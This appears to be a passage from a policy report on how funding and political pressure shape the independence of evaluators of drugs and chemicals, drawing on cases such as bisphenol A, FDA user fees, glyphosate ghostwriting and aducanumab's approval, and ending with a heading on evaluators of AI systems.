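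Trials that compare two companies' drugs make it easier to rule out the first explanation. In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and his colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. The sponsor's drug came out ahead overall in 90 per cent of the company-funded trials. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, depending on which company funded the trial, so the companies could not all have been backing the best drug.

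A company can get such results without falsifying anything. Suppose it is comparing its new antipsychotic with an old one. If it gives patients a high dose of the old drug, they will tremble more, and the new drug will seem to have milder side effects. If it gives them a low dose, the old drug will control their symptoms less well, and the new one will seem more effective. In either case, the staff can follow the trial plan perfectly. Bero also listed how the question is framed, how the data are analysed and how the conclusions are worded as ways a sponsor can influence a study.

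An unhelpful comparison usually breaks no rule, so someone independent has to object before the trial starts. The FDA can object to trials it will use to decide whether to approve a drug, but it has less influence over trials a company runs later to persuade doctors to switch. AI developers have kept more control over their evaluations than drug companies have, since they often choose and pay their outside evaluators (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

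### Bisphenol A

There is much less evidence of this kind for chemicals. Tweedale, the consultant who criticised Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in 2010, knew of dozens of reviews that linked company funding to favourable results for drugs. For industrial chemicals he listed only four, one of which was a count of studies on bisphenol A.

In 2005, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes published a count of 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A. Of the 104 that governments had funded, 94 reported a significant effect, which vom Saal and Hughes counted as harm. None of the 11 industry-funded studies did. If funding made no difference, the chance that all 11 would be among the 21 studies that reported no significant effect would be about one in two billion.

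That calculation treats the studies as independent, but some laboratories, including vom Saal's own, produced several of them. The count also combined studies of different questions. Academics who measured many features of the brain and reproductive organs would have found some significant differences by chance. Even so, chance and repeated studies from the same laboratories are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

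The choice of animal probably explains part of the difference in findings. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that some of the negative studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Since bisphenol A acts like a weak oestrogen, those rats were a poor choice for finding its effects. A laboratory that tests mostly large doses can also miss an effect that occurs only at small ones. Many rat feeds contain soya, which has plant oestrogens, so the untreated animals may already be getting a similar substance, which would make an effect of bisphenol A harder to detect. Standard studies also measured outcomes such as organ weights and fertility, while many academics looked for subtler changes in behaviour or tissue.

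A company might choose an insensitive strain of rat on purpose, or because its laboratory has used that strain for years and knows which tumours to expect. We cannot tell from the count which happened. In either case, paying different scientists would not help much if they all used the same strain.

The government then tested what would happen if both sides studied the same animals. In 2008 the National Toxicology Program had expressed "some concern" about bisphenol A's effects on the brain, behaviour and prostate gland in fetuses, infants and children, according to Bucher and Birnbaum. FDA was less worried. The two agencies set up a joint project, CLARITY-BPA, at FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research. FDA's staff ran a conventional two-year study under GLP. They also supplied animals and tissues to 13 government-funded academic researchers, who used their own methods. The academics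 received coded samples and had to submit their data before learning which rats had received bisphenol A.

Public money paid for all of it, so no plastics company could influence either group, but the two groups still disagreed. In 2018 FDA concluded from the conventional study that existing uses of bisphenol A were safe. Some rats on the lowest dose had more breast tumours than untreated rats, but rats on higher doses did not, so FDA's scientists doubted that bisphenol A was the cause. Several academics reported changes in the brain, prostate, ovaries and other organs, often at the lowest dose. They argued that hormones can have effects at small doses that disappear at larger ones. They also objected that FDA had again used a type of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. The rats reacted clearly to the higher of two doses of a strong artificial oestrogen, so FDA's experiment could detect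 some hormonal effects, though perhaps not weak ones.

European officials had a similar dispute over bisphenol A. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority set a temporary limit of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, based on kidney changes in mice in Rochelle Tyl's industry-funded study. In April 2023 it cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower, and concluded that many Europeans were exceeding it. The limit fell because the authority's experts based it on a different harm, even though they reduced the safety margin from 150 to 50. An academic study had found that mice exposed in the womb had more of a type of immune cell involved in inflammation.

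The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed, because they doubted that an increase in these cells in mice was evidence of disease in people. The German institute instead proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, based on effects on sperm. This was a thousand times higher than the European authority's new limit, but one-twentieth of the old one. In December 2024 the European Commission banned bisphenol A in most materials that touch food, with most of the changes due by July 2026.

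Company funding was therefore only part of the problem. Vom Saal and Hughes had good reason to distrust the industry's studies, and even the more cautious German review supported a much stricter limit than the one based on Tyl's mice. But publicly funded scientists reached conclusions a thousandfold apart because they disagreed about what counts as harm. Removing company funding could not settle that disagreement, although it did make the disagreement easier to see.

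State laboratories can also study questions that no company wants to pay for. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the National Toxicology Program studied the dust that emergency workers in New York had breathed. Bucher and Birnbaum also describe its Report on Carcinogens, a public list that grew from 26 entries in 1980 to 243 in 2014 and survived challenges in court. But public funding depends on politicians, who stopped the FDA's research on lead in 1937.

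### Paying the agency

In 1992 new drugs often waited more than two years for an FDA decision. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA agreed to meet performance goals, according to American Action Forum, a conservative think tank.

Fees from drug companies now pay for most of the FDA's drug review, up from about half in 2008. According to the agency's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, it spent $1.76 billion on drug review in fiscal year 2025, and fees covered 77 per cent of that. Fees and public funding together paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

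A company has much less control over FDA's reviewers than over a laboratory it hires. It cannot choose them or stop paying them if it dislikes their questions. It pays the application fee on submission, whether or not FDA approves the drug. FDA pools the fees, and in 2025 it charged no fee for about two fifths of applications (counting half-fee ones as half), mostly because the drugs were for rare diseases.

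FDA also charges companies a yearly fee for each approved product. In 2025 this fee was just over $400,000, while the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The yearly fees are supposed to supply 80 per cent of the income, but approving more drugs would hardly change the total FDA aims to collect each year, because a formula in the law fixes it. If more products share the cost, the fee for each one goes down.

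The fees helped speed up review. GAO reported in 2002 that the typical time to approve an ordinary new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Both the companies and the patients who needed those drugs benefited. Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues concluded in 2003 that FDA had become faster because it had more staff, whether fees or taxes paid their salaries. That is a good argument for giving the agency enough money, but taxes could have paid for the same improvement.

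Taxpayers still fund part of drug review, however. FDA can use the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review, based on what it spent in 1997 and adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it spent $399 million of public money, 39 per cent above the minimum. The public's share shrank because fees grew much faster than public funding. FDA spent $292 million from fees in the programme's first five years, and $5.4 billion from 2018 to 2022.

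### Bargaining with the companies

The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out what the agency will do with the money. The companies can reasonably expect to know what they are paying for, but no other group affected by FDA's decisions gets the same role in deciding how the agency works.

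The current law runs out in September 2027. FDA and industry representatives held 127 negotiating sessions on the next letter (Orelli, *BIO 2026*, 2026). The discussions were detailed enough for industry to propose its own wording for a section on how FDA uses patients' experience of their illnesses, according to February minutes reported in RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. Patient and consumer groups had separate consultation meetings with FDA. The seventh, in May, was a half-hour video call to confirm that the negotiations with industry had ended, according to the minutes (FDA, 2026).

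FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026 and took public comments until October 16. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes its main provisions. FDA would give priority to questions about the design of trials that decide whether a drug works, which could prevent companies from running the wrong trial. It would hold more meetings about problems in factories, and could extend its deadline once, by three months, while a company fixed them. An outside organisation would study how to avoid unnecessary rejections and missed deadlines. FDA would also keep investing in Sentinel, its system for tracking drug safety after approval.

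Most of these changes would help companies get decisions sooner, but few would obviously make FDA less careful. A proposed change to the fees is a clearer example of outside priorities entering the system. A company would pay half the usual application fee if its application included data from at least one early trial in the United States that started after October 1, 2027. Only American companies could get the small-business exemption. Supporting American research may be worthwhile, but a trial's location has little to do with how much work FDA must do to review it.

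The renewal date gives companies and Congress bargaining power over FDA. The agency cannot collect the fees without a new law, and at the end of September 2025 it had only about eleven and a half weeks' worth in reserve. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) expected the White House or Congress to be tempted to use the bill as a bargaining chip. FDA's supporters can also use a renewal bill to strengthen regulation. The 2007 renewal, listed in BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), was part of a law that also made registration compulsory for many trials and gave FDA new powers to require safety studies and label changes after approval.

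### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

FDA's main promise to companies has been to decide on time. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90 per cent of ordinary applications within ten months. It can meet this goal by rejecting a drug, and it often does turn applications down the first time. FDA's preliminary figures show first-attempt approval for 68 per cent of the ordinary applications filed in 2024 and 76 per cent of the priority applications. But a reviewer who is nearly satisfied as the deadline approaches may find it easier to approve the drug than to explain why more time is needed.

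Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. About 14 per cent of the drugs approved near the deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

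FDA disputed the data. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quoted its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, as saying that "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready". In July Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that many were missing from FDA's own records too. He published his data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

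Those percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the timing of approval were unrelated to safety, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The result therefore held after the correction, but it depended on so few drugs that reclassifying a few of them could change it considerably.

The two groups may also have differed in other ways. A drug with a complicated safety record might take longer to review and be more likely to cause problems later, with or without a deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used more data to show that approvals pile up just before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) replied that the analysis contained clear errors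 and left out obvious differences between the drugs. It found no reliable link after correcting for these problems. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also written the agency's 2008 letter, was defending his employer, and Carpenter was defending his own earlier findings.

The evidence that deadlines affect *when* FDA decides is much stronger than the evidence that they lead it to approve more dangerous drugs. Even if they do, the deadline would cause the harm, not the source of the money. Congress could keep the fees and give reviewers longer, or set a deadline without any fees, as it did in 1938. But FDA has agreed to its deadlines while negotiating with the companies that pay the fees, which is a good reason for someone outside those negotiations to study the deadlines' effects.

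### An institute with two kinds of sponsor

In 1980 EPA and the American car industry created the Health Effects Institute in Massachusetts to study the health effects of exhaust fumes, and agreed to share the cost. EPA needed the research, but carmakers did not trust studies from their regulator, and few other people would have trusted the industry's own. The institute's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had dismissed.

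The sponsors help identify broad research needs for a five-year plan, but they do not choose the scientists. HigherGov, a database of government spending, describes the process in its entry for EPA's latest grant. The institute invites proposals, usually once a year, and outside experts assess them. A research committee selects about four to eight studies, and an independent board gives final approval after examining how the committee chose them. When a study ends, a review committee separate from the one that selected it examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the report and commentary together.

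The system's most important test involved a study that the institute had not funded. Harvard scientists had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate in the most polluted city was 26 per cent higher than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A larger study by the American Cancer Society found a similar link between pollution and death rates. EPA used both studies to justify strict limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but Harvard had promised to keep the participants' medical details confidential.

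Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. A team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa got access to the original data, compared a sample of the records with the questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the calculations. For the six cities they got 28 per cent instead of 26. They then analysed the data in many other ways to see whether the result depended on the original scientists' choices. The link with deaths largely held, though it was weaker among people with more education, and in the Cancer Society's data sulphur dioxide also seemed to matter. The institute published the results in 2000 and still describes them as confirming the original findings.

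The reanalysis was more convincing than a defence by Harvard or EPA would have been, because the carmakers who helped pay for the institute stood to lose from stricter limits. It also protected people's privacy without asking everyone else to take Harvard's word. But a reanalysis can only find mistakes in the handling of data. It could not show what would have happened if the researchers had picked six different cities. Harvard also had to agree to share its records, since the institute has no legal power to demand them.

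On its *HEI Sponsors* page, the institute says that it "typically receives balanced funding" from EPA and the motor industry. Its accounts show less balance in the year to June 2025, when EPA's grants for the institute's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. EPA also paid $5.1 million for separate research on oil and gas production, so it was still the institute's largest funder overall. The institute spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million.

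In September 2025 EPA awarded the institute $15 million over five years for research on air pollution. The grant's official goals include clean air, American energy dominance and jobs in the car industry, so the government is not a disinterested sponsor either. The grant averages $3 million a year, while industry gives more than $5 million. Carmakers' larger contribution does not let them select studies or change results, but the institute would find it harder to survive without their money.

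## How have companies and governments influenced evaluators' judgements?

A company can influence evaluators without paying them. It may write the scientific articles they read, meet them dozens of times while they assess its product, or offer them jobs later. Politicians can dismiss the heads of agencies, cut their budgets and overrule their decisions. Scholars disagree about how often evaluators give in to such pressure and what would prove that they had.

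### When is it capture?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and benefit from it most. Suppose a rule costs every household a dollar and earns ten companies $10 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists, while few households will notice. Established companies may also welcome strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Stigler's theory fits the GRAS exemption better than it fits the 1962 drug law, which drug companies fought.

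John Abraham, the sociologist who criticised ICH, prefers the term "corporate bias". Governments want a successful drug industry as well as safe drugs, so they give companies privileged access to officials. In a 1995 book on anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain and the United States, Abraham argued that regulators had repeatedly given manufacturers the benefit of scientific doubts. Regulators can favour companies in this way without being bribed, even in a powerful agency.

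Sheila Jasanoff put more weight on the science itself. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she argued that regulatory science mixes facts and policy from the start, because officials need answers before scientists agree. The FDA's hundredfold safety margin, for example, rests partly on biology and partly on a choice about how careful to be. If Jasanoff is right, two honest panels can read the same studies and disagree even when no company is involved.

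Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought critics used the word "capture" too freely. They wanted accusers to say what the public interest required, and to show that policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry had intended this and acted to bring it about. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Few accusers can prove intent, since companies rarely write down their intentions where outsiders can read them. The case of the weedkiller glyphosate is unusual because lawsuits made its maker's emails public.

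### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. EPA reached the same conclusion.

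Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) explained the disagreement from the European side in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They worked for the authority and its German partner institute, so they were defending their own assessment.

| | IARC | European Food Safety Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can it cause cancer? | Can it cause cancer, and are people exposed to enough to matter? |
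| Substance | Glyphosate and the products containing it, taken together | Glyphosate alone, with each product assessed separately |
| Company studies | Summaries that regulators had published | Full reports, including five animal studies IARC did not use |
| Evidence from people | "Limited" | "Very limited" |
| Evidence from animals | Sufficient | Not enough to classify it as a carcinogen |

Both panels had the same studies of people, which mostly concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Some researchers had asked patients and healthy people which pesticides they had used, and several of these studies linked glyphosate to the disease. But someone with cancer may search their memory harder than a healthy person. Other researchers questioned farmers first, then waited to see who fell ill, and found no link. The European experts gave this second kind of study more weight.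 In 2018 the largest study of this kind, which followed more than 54,000 pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina, again found no overall link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

The dispute over the animal studies was more technical. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, a paper from a scientific workshop, argues that this dispute mattered more than the difference in the questions the agencies asked. An evaluator can compare each dosed group with the untreated animals, or test whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. Under EPA's own guidelines, a significant result in *either* test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. Yet EPA and the European authority discounted some rising trends partly because the comparisons with untreated animals were not significant.

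In a mouse study of glyphosate that Monsanto submitted in the 1980s, the strength of the evidence depended on which groups were compared. Pathologists found kidney tumours in none of 49 untreated male mice, none of 49 on the lowest dose, one of 50 on the middle dose and three of 50 on the highest. If we compare only the highest dose with no dose, chance would put all three tumours in the treated group about 12 per cent of the time. If we compare all four groups, chance would concentrate the tumours at high doses this strongly only about 2 per cent of the time. In 1985 the EPA's scientists classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen.

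Monsanto then hired a pathologist, Marvin Kuschner, who re-examined the slides and found a small tumour in one of the untreated mice. A panel of pathologists accepted his diagnosis. That one extra tumour raises the p-value from 2 per cent to 6.5 per cent, just above the conventional limit of 5, although IARC's panel used an approximate version of the test and still found a significant trend. EPA dropped its classification, and in 1991, after more studies, it decided there was evidence that glyphosate did not cause cancer. Kuschner may well have been right about the slide, but nobody had as much reason to pay for a second look at the treated mice as Monsanto had for the untreated ones.

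The agencies also had reasonable arguments for caution about trends. Anyone who examines many kinds of tumour in a dozen studies will find some patterns by chance. The mice on the highest dose also ate nearly 5 grams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day, almost ten thousand times the European acceptable daily intake.

Critics also saw a pattern in the tests for genetic damage. According to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, regulators relied mostly on companies' own tests, of which about 1 per cent were positive. Charles Benbrook, an economist who had testified for people suing Monsanto, counted the published tests that IARC used and found that about 70 per cent were positive. This large gap doesn't show whether IARC or the regulators were wrong, because many of the published tests used the commercial weedkiller, whose other ingredients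 may be more toxic than glyphosate, and journals prefer positive results.

European regulators were not generally more lenient than IARC. Tarazona and his colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both had assessed and found equivalent classifications for about half. The European Union was stricter on 14 and more lenient on 11. Eight of those 11 came from recent IARC reviews, so the two systems may have been diverging, or IARC may have been choosing pesticides that already worried people.

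In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned the human health part of EPA's decision on the weedkiller glyphosate. The judges found EPA's cancer conclusion "in tension with parts of the agency's own analysis", as quoted by Genetic Literacy Project (2022), a site that defends glyphosate. EPA withdrew the decision, as Food Safety Magazine reported, and had to start again.

### Ghostwriting

A 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people, and it became one of the most cited articles on glyphosate. In 2017 a lawsuit brought by people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma made some of Monsanto's emails public. In one, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), an employee proposed a new paper that Monsanto would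 write, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

Other researchers kept citing the review, mostly without mentioning the emails. In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes, who had traced its influence, asked the journal to retract it. Martin van den Berg, one of the editors, said nobody had complained to him before. He retracted it late that year. He wrote in the notice that Monsanto's employees appeared to have helped write the article without being named as authors, and that its conclusions on cancer relied on the company's unpublished studies although other studies existed. Nestle (2026), a nutrition scholar who reproduces parts of the notice, also lists a concern that Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it.

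Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the article had acknowledged the help of Monsanto's scientists. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, called the retraction censorship. The 66 signatories, who include Roger McClellan, the former head of the chemical industry's toxicology institute, pointed out that van den Berg had identified no scientific error. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not have shared them, and the original article stated this. Williams's college had looked into the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no evidence for it. Ten signatories disclosed work or payments connected with glyphosate or with companies that had an interest in it.

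The signatories were right that bad authorship does not make a conclusion false. But a review article is useful mainly because somebody has judged which studies to include and how far to trust them. Readers use the authors' names to decide whether to rely on that judgement, so they needed to know if Monsanto had made it. The signatories' evidence that independent reviewers later agreed is also weaker than they suggest. One of the reviews they cite had a Monsanto employee among its authors, and another needed a long correction in 2018 because its authors had not fully disclosed the company's involvement.

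Regulators that can demand a company's raw data have less need of its summary, so the article probably mattered less to them than to doctors, journalists and other scientists, who had no such access. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, because its staff had the original studies. The EPA has said that its new assessment will not rely on the article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

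In another email, from 2015, a Monsanto employee reported a conversation with Jess Rowland, a manager in EPA's pesticide office, about a separate review of glyphosate that the health department was planning. According to the employee, Rowland said that if he could kill the review he "should get a medal". A draft of the review did not appear until 2019. On the other side, Christopher Portier, a statistician who advised IARC's panel without a vote, began consulting for a law firm pursuing glyphosate claims soon after the panel's verdict.

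These documents prove that Monsanto secretly shaped the scientific literature and tried to influence officials, which satisfies what is usually the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The test also requires showing that EPA would have reached a different verdict without the company's efforts and that the public would have been better off if it had, and nobody has shown either.

They also don't show whether glyphosate causes cancer. In November 2026 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, the federal institute that houses the National Toxicology Program, released three draft reviews of the existing research. Gillam (2026), in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, emphasised the reviews' finding of a "positive association" between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and immune system. The epidemiologist who writes as Health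 Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, quoted the reviewers' admission that they could not reasonably rule out chance. He also noted that the two studies the reviewers rated most highly showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Both accounts are accurate, and the reviewers' summary was that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen". Researchers were still divided in December, according to PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026).

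Politicians both for and against glyphosate are pressing its evaluators. The health department asked for the new reviews, and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., campaigned against glyphosate for years before taking office. The institute had set out its methods in a protocol dated March (NIEHS, 2026), which makes it easier to check whether the reviewers changed their approach to suit him. Meanwhile, President Trump signed an order to increase American production of glyphosate, according to NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, met the pesticide industry to discuss "legal/judicial issues" months before the government supported the company at the Supreme Court, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. In August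 EPA (2026) planned to finish its new assessment by the end of the year, but in September *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reported that it was due early in 2027.

The company won its case in June 2026. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that people can no longer sue a manufacturer under state law for omitting a cancer warning if EPA approved the label without one. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. Manufacturers can fairly object to fifty states contradicting a federal label, but the ruling makes EPA's judgement matter more and blocks the kind of lawsuit that revealed how Monsanto had tried to influence that judgement.

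### Aducanumab

The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 after an open dispute among its staff. The manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped two identical trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. When Biogen analysed the complete data, patients on the high dose had declined 22 per cent less than patients on placebo in one trial and 2 per cent more in the other. The benefit in the better trial was 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. About a third of patients on the high dose had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

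FDA's neurology office, under Billy Dunn, found the successful trial persuasive and looked for reasons the other had failed, such as differences in how long patients had taken the full dose. Tristan Massie, the statistician on the review, thought these explanations came too late to be trusted and wanted another trial. His caution made sense. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding in each trial, it is nearly eighty times as likely to succeed in exactly one of two trials as in both. In November 2020 FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

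FDA then approved aducanumab on different grounds, using its accelerated approval procedure. This lets FDA accept a change in the body that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and require a further trial afterwards. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. But FDA had told its advisers that it was not relying on amyloid, so they had never discussed whether it should, and three of them resigned after the approval.

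Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Their staff reported in December 2022 that the process was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges between FDA and Biogen in one year, and FDA had failed to keep proper records of some of them. The agency and the company had also written the advisers' briefing document together, which was very unusual. FDA's own review found the contacts appropriate. In January 2025 the health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including Aduhelm's.

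Other institutions limited the effect of the decision. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against approving the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

Abraham's theory explains this case better than Stigler's. Biogen worked hard for approval, but so did many patients and the Alzheimer's Association, and no inquiry found that anyone had bribed a reviewer. Officials who had worked closely with the company resolved a serious doubt in its favour. Their bet on amyloid later gained some support when lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27 per cent in a large trial. But they did not have that result when they approved aducanumab, and the people whose job was to challenge them had opposed approval.

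### Where reviewers go next

Dunn left FDA in February 2023 and within a few months joined the board of Prothena, a company developing Alzheimer's drugs. There is no evidence that he had such a job in mind when he judged aducanumab. His move was fairly typical. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 on 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. In 2018 *Science* reported that, of 16 medical reviewers who had worked on 28 approvals and then left the agency, 11 were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated. Genevieve Kanter and Carpenter found that 32 per cent of political appointees across the health department between 2004 and 2020 left for industry.

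These figures count the jobs reviewers took, so they can't show whether reviewers were lenient. For that, we would need to compare how reviewers treated their future employers with how they treated other companies. Economists have done this for American patent examiners and found that they granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the US financial regulator found that those who later joined firms defending companies had, if anything, been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show how good they were. Drug reviewers might behave like either the examiners or the lawyers.

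A ban on moves between FDA and industry would make it harder for FDA to recruit. Few employers outside government and industry need someone who knows how to design a drug trial, so a young doctor might refuse a government job that ruled out working in industry later. FDA also benefits from reviewers who have seen how companies work. A waiting period before former reviewers can represent companies to their old colleagues, together with public records of who worked on what, would deal with the worst cases with fewer drawbacks.

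### Pressure from above

Prasad later came under political pressure. He became head of FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products in 2025, resigned in July after a dispute over a gene therapy and attacks by a right-wing activist, and returned within two weeks. His predecessor, Peter Marks, was forced out in March and wrote that Kennedy wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". At least five people led FDA's drug centre during 2025.

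That spring the health department announced that FDA would lose 3,500 jobs. It promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but they rely on many of the people who left, such as librarians, lawyers and the staff who arrange inspectors' travel. In June FDA also created vouchers for drugs that served "national priorities", promising a decision within one or two months. It later added affordability to the criteria. In November it gave vouchers for two obesity drugs on the day their makers agreed to lower prices for the government. Lower prices are good, but they don't affect how carefully FDA needs to read an application.

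EPA made deeper changes to its science. In July 2025 it announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, whose toxicologists worked separately from the officials who write rules, and cut its total staff by 23 per cent from January's level. Some of the scientists moved to the offices that review pesticides and new chemicals, where hundreds of applications were overdue. Others went to a new office under the administrator. Companies waiting for decisions had reason to welcome the move, but it left fewer scientists free to study chemicals that the agency's leaders did not want to hear about. In October 2026 *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda*, a brief by the environmental campaign group NRDC, accused the government of systematically defunding cancer prevention and research. NRDC counts more than 500 harmful actions, but it includes policies it opposes as well as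 cuts, so the total is a poor measure of how much expertise the agencies have lost.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, it ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) predicts that the two decisions will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies.

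The immediate effect on drugs and chemicals is smaller than that. Under *Loper Bright*, if EPA and a company disagree about what Congress meant by "unreasonable risk", a judge now decides without deferring to EPA, but judges still give agencies considerable latitude on whether a rat study shows harm. *Slaughter* concerns commissions whose members Congress had protected from dismissal, whereas FDA and EPA each have a single head whom the president could already dismiss. The decision matters more for bodies that protect people from unsafe products such as toys. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) mentions such bodies among those affected.

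Reviewers have more to fear from what the Court left open than from what it decided. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court's reasoning may apply to lower-ranking officers and to the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide for over a year because her superiors supported her. If a president could dismiss reviewers directly, a company with allies in the White House would not need to persuade the reviewers' superiors.

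### Did evaluators exchange one master for another?

As evaluators separated from industry, they came to depend to some extent on politicians, and they could hardly have avoided it. Only a legislature can give officials the power to keep a product off the market, and it can also cut their funding. In 1937, long before *Slaughter*, growers used Congress to stop the FDA's research on lead. Companies also remain powerful when politicians are in charge, because they can lobby the politicians instead of the scientists.

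Depending on companies for money can protect evaluators from government cuts. Companies' fees pay for most of FDA's drug review, and in 2025 the health department said it would spare drug reviewers from job cuts. EPA's research office, which depended on public money, closed. The government may have had other reasons for treating them differently, but drug companies had a strong interest in keeping reviewers at work because they lose sales when reviews are late, while no industry had a similar interest in keeping scientists who might find new hazards in its chemicals.

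Reputation gives an agency some protection from politicians, and rules about procedure give it more. In December 2011 FDA's scientists concluded that a morning-after pill, Plan B One-Step, was safe to sell without a prescription to women and girls of any age. President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled them, which no health secretary had publicly done before. In 2013 a federal judge ordered FDA to lift the restrictions and called the secretary's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified". The judge could do this because the scientists had put their conclusion on record and the law required the government to give reasons for rejecting it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose such general procedural rules, so they remain available after *Slaughter*.

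## How independent are the evaluators of AI systems today?

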